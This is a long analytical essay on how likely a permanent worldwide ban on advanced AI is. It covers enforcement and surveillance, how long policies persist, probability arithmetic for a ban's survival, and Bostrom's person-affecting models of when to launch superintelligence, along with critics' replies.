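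Phones and laptops would matter only if someone could combine enough of them. The planners estimate that training one leading model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, too many for anyone to enlist in secret. They expect trouble if production of consumer hardware roughly doubles, which could happen in the mid-2030s even without an AI boom. Governments might then have to cap production or require chips that can't train AI. Some of Astral Codex Ten's readers doubt that such chips are possible, because AI uses the same kind of arithmetic as computer graphics. One contrasts this with uranium enrichment, an industrial process that no consumer needs at home.

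Barnett's conclusion is weak for the first decade of a ban but considerably stronger for the fourth. Even supporters of *AI 2040* concede that a ban would be hard to sustain in the long run. *Introducing Plan A* expects that a university department will one day be able to train dangerous AI on its own equipment, that no agreement between distrustful powers could survive this, and that preventing it altogether might take "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or a general economic slowdown. It recommends finishing the safety work within a few decades, before that choice arises. That option is open to people who want a pause but not to those who want permanent relinquishment.

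The step about world government is the least secure. Barnett thinks a world government might even mean war with countries that refused to join. Carlsmith doubts that creating a world state would be wise, but points to treaties, inspection bodies and export controls as ways for governments to coordinate without one. Rodriguez and Cox report that *AI 2040* has no global regulator either, since each country would regulate its own companies and let the others check that it does.

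Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* (2023) calls it silly to worry about a world dictatorship, because treaties that ask too much usually go unsigned or don't work. It argues that people who dislike AI enough to support a ban would stop supporting it once it interfered with their own laptops. This doesn't quite refute Barnett, who says readers can take his argument as showing either that a very long ban is infeasible or that a successful one would be terrible. Permanent relinquishment is unlikely on the first reading, and bad on the second for reasons unrelated to the loss of AI. Barnett adds that the damage might persist after a ban ended, much as decades of communist rule still affect how people vote in eastern Germany.

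### Heninger's reply

American regulators made nuclear power uneconomic to expand, and they didn't have to wiretap physicists to do it. Heninger thinks rules on AI could work the same way, while the rest of society carried on as before. *Pause For Thought* gives the similar example of California, which has nearly banned building houses. Alexander suspects that a century ago people would have said this was impossible without a very competent police state.

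Neither example closely matches AI, because nobody can build a house or a reactor in secret. Heninger's better argument is that when regulation crushes a centre of innovation, the innovation usually doesn't move to another country. Most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, which took a long time to assemble the necessary skills, money and customs. Countries that flout international rules rarely attract inventive people, and those who move abroad may still be within reach of the law. The United States tried the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried in New York although he had moved his business to the Bahamas, and Swiss police arrested football officials at its request.

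This is less reassuring because AI has more than one cluster. China already has several developers close behind the American leaders, and American courts can't shut them down. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposes a pause, expects the least cautious researchers to join laboratories in countries that don't pause, and thinks many could do so remotely. So Heninger's argument mainly supports a ban that includes China. If the American and Chinese governments both joined, the remaining countries would have few of the necessary chips and people.

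Heninger also expects algorithmic progress to slow dramatically during a long ban, as money and talent leave for other fields. In the example above, this would delay the point when small groups become dangerous from about eight years towards 30 or 40. This assumes that Barnett is wrong to credit most of the progress to small-scale work. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, a recent proposal, makes the same assumption. It recommends slowing algorithmic progress by limiting the compute that AI companies spend on their own research, which makes sense only if that research depends on large amounts of compute.

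Since Heninger wrote in 2023, AI has begun to do some of the work of researchers who leave the field. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* reports a simple forecast by the evaluation group METR that AI will be able to do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. If a ban begins after capable research models are available for download, small groups could use them for research they would have had to do themselves under a 2023 ban, though they would still need compute for experiments.

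Heninger thinks preventing an invention is much easier than preventing its spread. A ban on advanced AI would still be an attempt to prevent an invention, but with each year of delay, more of the tools needed to build it become available.

### If surveillance becomes cheap

Barnett illustrates his police state with an example from Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that some future invention might make civilisation impossible to protect by ordinary means. Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted video and sound to a computer all day. AI classifies wearers' hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the feed and can question the wearer or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Software blurs intimate body parts, and other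 officials and programs monitor the officers for abuse.

Bostrom was thinking of inventions that would let one person destroy a city, and he deliberately left aside the case against mass surveillance. He told Cherwell, an Oxford student newspaper, that his paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance", but he did work out what it might cost. If the price fell to about $140 per person a year, a government could watch the whole world for less than 1% of world output. Bostrom thought the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

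A critic of Heninger's essay argues that history is a poor guide because past rulers lacked the means to watch everyone and so could enforce only crude bans, whereas swarms of cheap drones with AI on board could soon police large areas of land. This kind of surveillance does not require advanced AI. OpenAI already screens ChatGPT conversations for threats. After a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, it emerged that about a dozen of its employees had earlier debated whether to report the killer's account to the police, and that managers had decided against it. A ban on advanced AI that spared existing models would leave governments with everything they needed to build a surveillance system.

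If this is right, Barnett underestimated how feasible a very long ban is, but he may also have underestimated how bad it could be. A government that could find every illegal training run could also find every dissident, so it would no longer have to fear a revolt and could ban whatever else it disliked.

Heninger doubts that a police state would be more likely than ordinary regulation to last 1,000 years. He thinks that institutions survive that long only if the elite keeps believing in them, and that the Soviet Union fell when its elite stopped. Automated surveillance might let a regime survive with fewer believers, because it would need fewer officers and informers.

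## How long a worldwide ban could last, and the resulting probability

Whether a police state or a few hundred inspectors enforced a worldwide ban, enforcement would have to continue under one government after another. New governments could end the ban, but evidence on ordinary policies suggests that they undo much less of what earlier governments did than one would think.

### How long ordinary policies last

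The economist Zachary Freitas-Groff studied more than 800 American state policies that voters narrowly passed or narrowly rejected in referendums since 1900. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy*, passing a referendum made a policy over 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later.

To separate the effect of passing a law from the effect of its popularity, Freitas-Groff used a regression-discontinuity design, which compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. Simply counting how many old laws survive would mix the two effects, because popular laws probably last longer. The cut-off here is the share of the vote a measure needs, usually 50%, and he looked at votes within 2.5 points of it. A measure that wins 50.4% probably has similar support and similar backers to one that wins 49.6%, so which of them becomes law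 is close to luck. If the two groups look very different decades later, the likely reason is that one group passed.

A century later, just under 80% of the policies that had narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had narrowly failed. The second figure is that high because supporters often tried again and won, mostly within the first few decades.

The 80% figure is more useful for an AI ban, because the question is whether the ban survives. Losing a fifth of policies in a century averages about 0.22% a year. At that rate, about 11% would last 1,000 years, though nobody can check this because no American state has existed for even 300. Only policies from the early twentieth century are old enough to count towards the 100-year figure, so it is based on a fraction of the 800.

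Freitas-Groff thinks policies last mainly because people stop thinking about them. Interest peaks around the vote and then falls, and politicians rarely repeal a law that few voters remember. He found no evidence that people come to like a policy after living under it. This counts somewhat against Barnett's suggestion that people living under a long ban would come to see the absence of advanced AI as natural.

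A ban on advanced AI would be hard to forget. Policies in the study were less likely to last if they directly affected many people or had drawn a lot of news coverage before the vote. Neither a policy's projected cost nor a rough rating of its importance predicted whether it would last. So the high stakes alone might not end a ban on AI, but constant reminders could, such as news that a rival country was cheating or that a disease still had no cure.

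Freitas-Groff found a similar pattern in smaller samples of Congressional legislation and referendums in other countries, but none of these policies was a treaty. A state law stays in force when someone breaks it, but one government that left an AI treaty and built the technology would end the ban for everyone. Leaving a treaty also takes only one government's decision, whereas repealing a state law takes a majority. And a state rarely gains much at its neighbours' expense by repealing a law.

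Treaties are more durable than state laws in one respect. If lifting an AI ban lawfully requires every party's consent, a single government that still believes in the ban can block the others. It would still be easy for the others to end the ban by defecting.

### What a yearly chance of reversal implies

If a ban has the same chance *h* of ending each year, its chance of lasting at least *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*. With a 1% chance of ending each year, its chance of lasting at least 50 years is 0.99^50, or about 61%.

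| Chance of reversal each year | Lasts 10 years | 50 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 99% | 97% | 93% | 50% |
| 0.22%, as for the narrowly passed state policies | 98% | 90% | 80% | 11% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1% in each of five states, any of which can end the ban | 61% | 8% | 0.7% | Practically zero |

A small yearly risk of a ban ending can make it very unlikely to last 1,000 years. At a 1% yearly risk, the chance is about one in 23,000. For the ban to have an even chance of lasting that long, the yearly risk would have to be about 0.07%, or one in 1,400.

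The last row assumes that five states could each build advanced AI and that each has a 1% chance of defecting every year. The ban lasts 50 years only if none of them defects in that time, which has a probability of 0.99^250, or 8%. If only two states could build it, the probability would be 37%, which is one reason it matters that the United States and China together dominate the supply of AI chips. The calculation assumes that the states defect independently. If the same crisis would make all five defect at once, the chance of the ban lasting 50 years is closer to 61%.

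We can't tell from history which row is right. The world has gone 46 years without a nuclear test in the atmosphere. The chance of a run that long would be 63% if the yearly chance of a test were 1%, and 97% if it were 0.07%. The record is consistent with both rates, which lead to opposite conclusions about a thousand-year ban. At 5% a year, the chance of such a run would be only 9%, so the record counts against rates that high.

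The yearly chance probably wouldn't stay the same, either. In Freitas-Groff's data, most of the change comes in the early decades, so a policy that has lasted 50 years has better prospects than a new one. An AI ban would also face an opposing trend, because falling computing prices would keep making it cheaper to defect. Suppose the yearly risk starts at 0.5% and doubles every 50 years. The ban then has a 47% chance of lasting a century but only a 2% chance of lasting two.

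Uncertainty about the yearly risk that a ban ends also greatly changes the estimate. Suppose someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.05%. The ban has a 61% chance of lasting 1,000 years if the risk is 0.05% and almost no chance if it is 1%, so its overall chance is about 30%. Using the average risk of 0.525% would wrongly give about 0.5%. One chance in 23,000 is a fair estimate only for someone certain that the risk is 1% a year.

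Humanity would also have given up advanced AI for good if it died out from some other cause while the ban was in force. With a 0.01% yearly chance of extinction and a 1% yearly chance of reversal, extinction would come before reversal about 1% of the time.

### The argument that every possible technology arrives

Some people think advanced AI will probably be built eventually, whatever the yearly odds of a ban ending. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposes the Technological Completion Conjecture, which holds that unless scientific and technological work "effectively" ceases, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. On this view, funding and policy affect when and in what order capabilities arrive, but not which ones arrive in the end.

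His reason is that progress elsewhere makes a neglected technology easier to develop. If governments banned work on advanced AI but left the rest of science alone, chips would still improve for other purposes, neuroscientists would learn how brains work, and mathematicians would come to understand learning better. Eventually somebody would find an indirect way to build advanced AI, or the banned approach would become so easy that a tiny effort would be enough.

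Bostrom says the conjecture could be false in two ways. A capability might be so hard to achieve that no amount of effort would succeed, or people might be able to develop a technology and never do so, even though research in general continues. The second case is permanent relinquishment. Accepting the conjecture therefore means assuming that relinquishment won't happen, so the conjecture can't be used to prove that it won't.

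The challenges he sets for anyone who predicts relinquishment are stronger. Such a person would have to explain how enough people came to want it, how it took effect everywhere, so that no country or underground movement continued, and how it avoided being overturned for tens of thousands of years. The explanation also could not rely on anything, such as mind control or intensive global surveillance, that would itself transform the human condition.

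The last requirement matters less for AI than it did for Bostrom's purpose. He was asking whether humanity might stay at roughly its present level forever, whereas a world that gave up only advanced AI could still change freely in other ways. But giving up only AI makes the other challenges harder, because progress in the rest of science keeps making advanced AI easier to build.

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, sets out three levels of ban. Humanity could keep today's systems and forbid stronger ones, though the line between them would be fuzzy. It could forbid machine learning altogether. Or it could forbid artificial computation, for example by outlawing programming languages. A wider ban would make it less likely that someone reaches advanced AI by accident, but people would give up more under it and so have more reason to repeal it. The philosophers want a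 ban that is an equilibrium, meaning one that the parties have no reason to abandon, and it isn't clear that any of the three levels qualifies.

Another doubt is that Bostrom's conjecture concerns capabilities, not particular machines. If biologists learned to make people far more intelligent, humanity might gain much of what it would want from advanced AI without building any. In a footnote to his 2026 paper, Bostrom reports that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a team of genetically engineered "supergeniuses" to guide the world through the transition to superintelligence. In their plan the geniuses would help to end the ban, but they might also make ending it unnecessary.

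Technology may also be path dependent, meaning that where it ends up depends heavily on where it started. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould asked whether evolution would produce anything familiar if the history of life ran again, and Clancy's *Are Technologies Inevitable?* asks the same about inventions. The number of possible combinations of ideas is enormous, inventors explore them rather haphazardly, and whatever gets an early lead tends to attract more money and talent. This suggests that another history might have produced very different machines.

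Clancy accepts much of this but thinks it has limits. The useful part of that enormous space may be small, inventors, unlike evolution, can look ahead, and many paths may lead to the same regularities in nature. He concludes that policy can greatly affect the timing, order and details of technologies, but that major ones will probably appear eventually in some form.

Advanced AI looks more like a major technology than a detail, because the human brain shows that physical systems can be intelligent and there may be several ways to build one. But Clancy considers the effects of accident, not of governments policing one branch of research for centuries. A deliberate ban could also benefit from path dependence. After a hundred years, money, talent and habits would have moved to other technologies, and fewer people would know how to return to AI, or care to. Path dependence is therefore a good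 reason to expect a ban to last longer than incentives alone suggest, but a weaker reason to expect it to last forever.

### The argument that only advanced AI could make a ban last

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that advanced AI could make it possible to build institutions that pursue the same goals for millions of years or more. The goals of existing institutions drift because the people who run them die and their successors want other things.

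Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, has developed the idea further. Its paper *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes a constitution that AI enforces exactly as its founders intended, as if the Supreme Court could ask Madison and Hamilton what they meant and had to accept their answers. Death has always made it harder for any set of values to last, but digital minds that can be copied perfectly need not die. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* counts the creation of AI-enforced institutions like this among several events that are fairly likely within our lifetimes and could have extremely lasting effects.

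If this is right, a world that bans advanced AI also gives up the best means of making the ban permanent. The ban would depend on officials who retire and voters who lose interest. Human institutions can last a very long time without keeping the same rules. The Catholic Church, for example, has outlasted its medieval prohibition on lending at interest.

Governments might build one advanced AI and use it to stop anyone else from building another. Such a ban could be extremely durable, but it wouldn't count as relinquishment, because the world would still have advanced AI, under a monopoly.

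The argument is less convincing if less advanced tools could help sustain a ban. Existing AI may already be good enough for much of the surveillance a ban would need. Medicine might lengthen lives without advanced AI, and if rulers lived for centuries, death would do less to limit how long they could keep a ban in place. A strong taboo may not need a designed institution. Cappelen and colleagues consider a hopeful case in which people come to regard research on more capable AI as they now regard human cloning, but they point out that no lesson from an accident has yet shaped a technology for a thousand years. The lock-in argument therefore shows that a permanent ban would be hard to sustain with the remaining tools, but it doesn't rule one out.

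### Published estimates and what they measure

Most published estimates are for outcomes less demanding than a permanent ban. The best known is from Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, which gives a 10–50% probability of a legal delay of more than ten years with no set end date. A delay that ended after twelve years would count, and Barnett gave no figure for a century-long or permanent one. Since a permanent legal ban would also meet his definition, his range is best read as an upper bound on the probability of such a ban.

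Bostrom gives no probability for permanent relinquishment. In 2009 he considered it relatively unlikely that humanity would stay near its present level. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, which summarises his 2026 paper, lists many ways a pause could backfire, including permanent relinquishment, secret development and cheating on treaties. His position amounts to unlikely but possible, which could mean any probability from one in a thousand to one in five.

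Cappelen and colleagues do give numbers, over a horizon of a few thousand years. They describe four ways in which humanity might survive AI:

- scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful;
- humanity bans it;
- powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy us; or
- people reliably detect and disable AI that does have such goals.

They then imagine several people with different outlooks and assign each person a probability for every story, assuming that the earlier stories have failed. So their figure for a ban applies only if no scientific barrier exists. The overall chance of a ban is that figure multiplied by the chance that there is no barrier.

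| Imagined outlook | Chance of no scientific barrier | Chance of a ban, if no barrier | Overall chance of a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Pessimist | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Person who favours aligned AI as the likeliest story | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Person who favours a ban as the likeliest story | 95% | 30% | 28.5% |

The strong optimist is far more confident than the pessimist that humanity would ban dangerous AI, but they end up with the same overall figure because the optimist thinks there will probably be nothing to ban. Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist's outlook inappropriate. They also imagine a hesitant pessimist who gives each story between 5% and 25%, which makes the overall chance of a ban between about 4% and 24%.

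These people are examples chosen to show how much the estimates can vary, and their numbers aren't forecasts. The numbers look high compared with the arithmetic above. Even a ban that everyone was certain to adopt would have a 10% chance of lasting 3,000 years only if the yearly risk of reversal were below about 0.08%. A 50% chance would require a yearly risk of about 0.02%, roughly a tenth of the rate for Freitas-Groff's state policies. The definitions also differ a little. Cappelen and colleagues are concerned with AI capable of threatening humanity's survival, so their ban might permit a system that only matched people at intellectual work.

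Some public forecasts cover the first step toward a worldwide ban, a treaty between the United States and China. On Metaculus, where members of the public forecast events, 29 forecasters give a 5% chance that the two countries will sign a treaty limiting artificial general intelligence before 2030. Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* includes a looser question, on whether both countries will be party to any treaty that controls AI development or only monitors it. Its 140 forecasters put this at 16% by 2030 and 25% by 2035. Neither question covers how long a treaty would last or whether other countries would join.

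### An illustration

The following calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. It splits permanent relinquishment into three steps and uses 1,000 years as a stand-in for "never":

1. The world adopts an effective ban before anyone builds advanced AI: 15%.
2. The ban, once adopted, survives its first 50 years: 40%.
3. A ban that has survived 50 years survives to year 1,000: 20%.

Multiplying the three gives 0.15 × 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.012, or 1.2%.

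The 15% is higher than the Metaculus figure for a treaty before 2030, because there may be time for one after 2030, but lower than the 25% for a much weaker treaty by 2035. A 40% chance that the ban survives 50 years implies a yearly risk of about 1.8%, which is somewhat higher than the 1% risk for a single state and much lower than the risk for five such states. A 20% chance that it survives the next 950 years implies a yearly risk of about 0.17%, close to the rate for the state policies.

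The probability is quite sensitive to the inputs. Each row below changes one input and keeps the other two fixed, except the last row, which changes all three.

| Input | Low value | Result | High value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption in time | 5% | 0.4% | 30% | 2.4% |
| Survival of the first 50 years | 10% | 0.3% | 80% | 2.4% |
| Survival from year 50 to year 1,000 | 1% | 0.06% | 50% | 3% |
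| All three | | 0.005% | | 12% |

The estimate for survival after the first 50 years has the widest range because there is the least evidence about it. Someone who trusts the completion conjecture would choose 1% or less, while someone who thinks a ban becomes more secure with age could defend 50%. Nobody has observed a modern ban for long enough to rule out either estimate.

The probability of each step also has to be conditional on the earlier steps, because a frightening accident could make governments both more likely to adopt a ban and more determined to keep it. Cappelen and colleagues think accidents are one of the main ways a ban could come about, especially if AI is clearly the cause and the accident can't be blamed on an easily fixed fault. Preventing an accident may therefore also prevent a ban, although the small accidents that are likely to happen persuade few people, and large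 ones are rare.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of such an accident. If it happens, the three steps have probabilities of 60%, 70% and 40%, which multiply to 17%. If it doesn't, they have probabilities of 10%, 20% and 5%, which multiply to 0.1%. The overall chance of permanent relinquishment is then about 1.8%, nearly all of it from the accident case. Averaging each step's probability across the two cases before multiplying would give 0.3%.

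The same starting inputs give much higher probabilities for shorter bans. If the yearly risk of the ban ending is constant within each period, the chance that the world adopts a ban and keeps it for ten years is about 12%, near the bottom of Barnett's range. The chance is 6% for 50 years and 5.5% for a century. On these numbers, a ban that lasts a century, and so outlasts nearly everyone now alive, is more than four times as likely as one that lasts 1,000 years.

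## What people alive today would lose

For nearly everyone alive today, a century-long ban on advanced AI would be as bad as a permanent one. What they would lose depends on how much advanced AI would have helped them and how likely it would have been to kill them.

Losses to people alive today are central on a person-affecting view, which holds that a choice matters because of how it affects people who exist, or who will exist whatever anyone chooses. On this view, relinquishment is a loss for a woman of 50 who dies of a cancer that advanced AI would have cured. It is not a loss for someone who would have been born in the year 3000 only if humanity had built advanced AI, because that person never exists. Extinction is bad on this view because it kills eight billion people, and preventing later generations does not make it worse. An impersonal view also counts the later generations, so it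 can lead to a very different judgment of how bad relinquishment would be.

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, counting only people who are already alive. About 170,000 people die every day, so he doesn't regard a world without superintelligence as a safe default. He compares building it to heart surgery for a patient with an otherwise fatal disease, whereas other writers have compared it to Russian roulette. The surgery could kill the patient, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many more years in better health.

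### Launching now or never

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. If nobody ever launches it, the average person lives another 40 years, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If a launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's chance of dying at about 0.07% a year, the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, so people live another 1,400 years on average. If a launch fails, everyone dies immediately.

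With a catastrophe risk of *x*, people alive today would live an average of (1 − *x*) × 1,400 more years if advanced AI were launched, compared with 40 if it were permanently relinquished. At a risk of 10%, launching gives 1,260 years, so each person would lose about 1,220 years of expected life under relinquishment. The break-even risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. Above that, they would be better off without the technology.

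The general condition for launching is

*x* < 1 − (q0·m1)/(q1·m0)

Here m0 is the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence (1/40, or 2.5%), and m1 is the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch (1/1,400). The quality of a year of life is q0 before the launch and q1 after it. If the two are equal, the formula gives 97%. If life afterwards is twice as good, it gives 98.6%, only slightly more, because the extra years already account for most of the gain.

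If success adds only 20 years, perhaps because ageing turns out to be much harder to treat than other diseases, the break-even risk falls to 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If it adds only 10 years, the risk falls to 20%. Some critics called the 1,400 years arbitrary, and one said Bostrom could as easily have chosen a million. He considers his figure conservative because it ignores what superintelligence might do about accidents and infectious diseases. But nobody has stopped a human from ageing, so the 97% depends mostly on an assumption about medicine. At a break-even risk of 97%, nearly everyone who has estimated the catastrophe risk should favour launching over never launching, but at 33% they would be divided.

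The model also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. If only one person in ten did, and the rest lived out their normal 40 years, the average would be 176 years and the break-even risk 77%. Nine people in ten would then face a 77% risk of death for no extra years, which the average doesn't show.

### Would the model accept killing most people?

Bostrom notes in a footnote that the catastrophe risk can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies, not only for the chance that everyone does. One critic points out that the model would then rate killing 97% of people so that the other 3% could live 1,400 more years exactly as highly as a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone. Most people would find the first option monstrous. Anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should think the launch is worse, since the surviving 3% could have descendants.

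Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when launching raises life expectancy. It was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, and it leaves out how the gains are shared and whether later years are worth as much as earlier ones. He also thought that killing people at random might differ morally from letting a technology proceed, even if the numbers matched. The killing would also leave some people with vastly longer lives than others, which matters to egalitarians who care about outcomes as well as chances.

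The two cases do differ on equality. The distinction between killing and letting a technology proceed is weaker, because launching a system that kills everyone is also doing something to them. The critic replied that the objection also applies to Bostrom's more elaborate models, only with smaller numbers.

### Choosing when to launch

A government does not have to choose between now and never. It could wait while researchers make the technology safer, though people would go on dying in the meantime. Bostrom models this by assuming that the catastrophe risk starts at p0 and that safety work removes a fixed fraction *g* of whatever risk remains each year. In continuous time the risk then falls at a rate r = −ln(1 − *g*), and after *t* years it is p0·e^(−r·t). A person's expected remaining years, if the launch happens at time *t*, are

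E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) · (1 − p0·e^(−r·t))/m1

The first term is the life that people can expect before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see it, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow. The launch date that gives the most expected years is

t* = (1/r)·ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)]

If the number inside the brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now.

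Suppose the initial risk is 50% and safety work cuts it by 10% a year. Then *r* is 0.105, and the number in the brackets is 0.5 × 0.130/0.0243, or about 2.7. Its logarithm is 0.99, and dividing that by 0.105 gives a wait of about 9.4 years. By then the risk has fallen to about 19%.

In the first year, waiting reduces the risk by about 5 percentage points. But 2.5% of people die that year, and they would have had an even chance of a very long life, so the loss is equivalent to about 1.25 points and waiting is clearly worthwhile. Once the risk is down to 19%, another year reduces it by just under 2 points, and the loss from deaths is also just under 2 points, so there is nothing to gain by waiting longer. Launching immediately would give people an average of 700 years of life, and waiting 9.4 years would give them 910. Waiting 50 years would reduce the risk to 0.3% but give only about 430 years,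 because in the model 71% of people would have died before the launch.

The formula gives these waiting times for other starting points:

| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No wait | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 21 years | 15 years | 4.8 years |
| Launch once the risk is down to | 69% | 32% | 19% | 3% |

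The strangest entry is for a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, where the best policy is to launch immediately. Waiting would lower the risk by only half a percentage point in the first year, and the deaths during that year would outweigh the reduction. The best wait is also short when progress is very fast, because the work is soon done.

In this model, permanent relinquishment is best only if the risk starts above 97% and safety work never brings it below that level. Yudkowsky and Soares might accept a starting risk close to that, but they expect people to solve the problem eventually, which would rule out permanent relinquishment. Assuming success adds only 20 years of life, permanent relinquishment is best if the risk never falls below 33%, and it is not absurd to think that safety research might get stuck above that level.

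The model doesn't lead to endless postponement either. The risk at which people should launch depends only on death rates and the pace of safety work, so recalculating it every year would give the same threshold while the actual risk moved towards it.

Assuming a constant death rate of 2.5% a year overstates the harm of waiting. That rate gives an average of 40 more years of life, but the current death rate is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year, or 62 million people (170,000 a day). Many people are young, so most deaths among those now alive will come later. If the death rate near the launch date were 1% a year, the wait in the worked example would rise from 9.4 years to about 17, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 8%. The comparison with never launching would stay the same, since it depends only on total life expectancy.

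### Impatience, caution and the worst off

Bostrom then adds preferences that many people have, starting with impatience, which he models with exponential discounting. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 expected years count as about 33 undiscounted years, and 40 count as about 18. This lowers the break-even risk for launching now rather than never from 97% to 44%, a much larger change than discounting makes to the best launch date.

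Better quality of life after the launch works in the opposite direction, since it makes people keener to reach that period. But this effect is limited. In the worked example with 3% discounting, people should still wait until the risk is below 34%, however good life afterwards would be, because they would lose that life if the launch killed them.

People also tend to be cautious with their lives. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, even if they were also given $10,000. Bostrom models this caution by valuing each extra year somewhat less than the one before, using a curve estimated from studies of health choices. The table shows the worked example with these assumptions added one at a time.

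| Assumptions | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Adding a 3% discount rate | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Also making life after launch twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Also making extra years worth less and less | 8.4 years | 21% |

In Bostrom's more realistic version of the model, safety research speeds up once the finished system exists, and it is usually best to pause for a few months or years at that point. In many cases it is also best to finish the system sooner than the world otherwise would. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but he says the models don't by themselves support any policy, since a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

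Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off, as prioritarians do, shortens the optimal delay before launching advanced AI. Someone who is old, ill or poor has less to lose from a failed launch and may not live to see a later launch. People in poor countries have fewer remaining years on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

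A different view of who is badly off, which Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, favors a much longer wait. It holds that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond that adds little, so the old have little to gain from a launch and the young have a great deal to lose. Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks people undervalue great age only because it now usually comes with illness and loneliness. Even with these problems, many old people want more time. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month out of a year of life in exchange for excellent health.

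This is a good reply to someone who thinks old people's lives are worth little. It is less convincing against someone who thinks a life has a natural length. That person may agree that a healthy 90-year-old should want to go on living but still deny that society should risk children's lives to give her another thousand years.

### Children and the survival of humanity

The fiercest critics of Bostrom's paper objected to its moral starting point. They argued that people alive today care not only about how long they live but also about their children having good lives and humanity continuing, so an analysis of what is good for existing people should include those wishes. One critic thought that indifference to the end of the world was closer to a sociopath's outlook than to a moral view that should guide governments. Defenders answered that many thoughtful people sincerely hold person-affecting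 views because they doubt that creating new happy people helps anyone.

In his paper, Bostrom suggests that young people might want an earlier launch for their parents' sake, and he thinks this roughly cancels out grandparents' wish to wait. This accounts for love for particular people who are already alive, but not for the wish that humanity should survive, which has no opposing wish to offset it.

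Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated view, or one group in a "moral parliament" where several theories vote. He had worked out the impersonal side in earlier papers, including *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He also thought governments behaved more like guardians of their present citizens than like trustees for all possible future people. His critics agreed that governments don't weigh present citizens and possible future people equally, but said this is very different from not minding if humanity ends.

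The disagreement has large practical consequences, because even a modest concern for later generations roughly doubles the wait before launch. It doesn't lead to permanent relinquishment, however. One critic proposed testing the model by supposing that people would sacrifice 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. In the worked example, they would accept an average of about 820 years instead of 910. They could then wait nearly 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%.

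### Medicine without advanced AI

People might live much longer even without advanced AI, because biologists could find ways to slow ageing, perhaps with the help of AI that a ban would allow. If medicine alone raised average remaining life to 400 years, the break-even risk of launching now instead of never would fall from 97% to 71%. At 1,400 years, superintelligence would add no years in this model, and the case for launching would depend entirely on a better quality of life.

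Bostrom considers what would happen if people became confident that medicine would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. He calculates that a 50-year wait for safer AI would then lead to no more deaths among them than a wait of under ten years would now. Critics complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he models the pace of safety research in great detail. His main results therefore treat the chance as practically zero.

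Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a later launch, but noted that progress so far has been slow and that expensive treatments would take a long time to reach most of the world. Critics also suggested cryonics, preserving people's bodies or brains after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. Bostrom replied that it may already work, but hardly anyone signs up. He also thought AI short of superintelligence might speed up longevity research, which he saw as another reason to hold any pause as late as possible.

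How much people would lose from permanent relinquishment depends on what medicine could achieve without advanced AI over many decades, not just the next ten years. A child born today might live to see 2110. It seems unreasonable to assume that medicine will hardly improve by then, or to count on it to stop ageing. If it did stop ageing, later generations would lose far less from a ban than people who are now old.

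### Faster growth against extinction

Bostrom's results come almost entirely from longer lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones began with consumption instead. He imagined a planner who can use an AI that raises consumption growth to 10% a year, five times the American average over the past 150 years, but that carries a 1% chance of killing everyone in each year of use. The planner must decide how long to use it. Jones called the 1% "completely made up", and he wanted to understand the trade-off, not to settle the question. The final version, *The AI Dilemma*, appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024.

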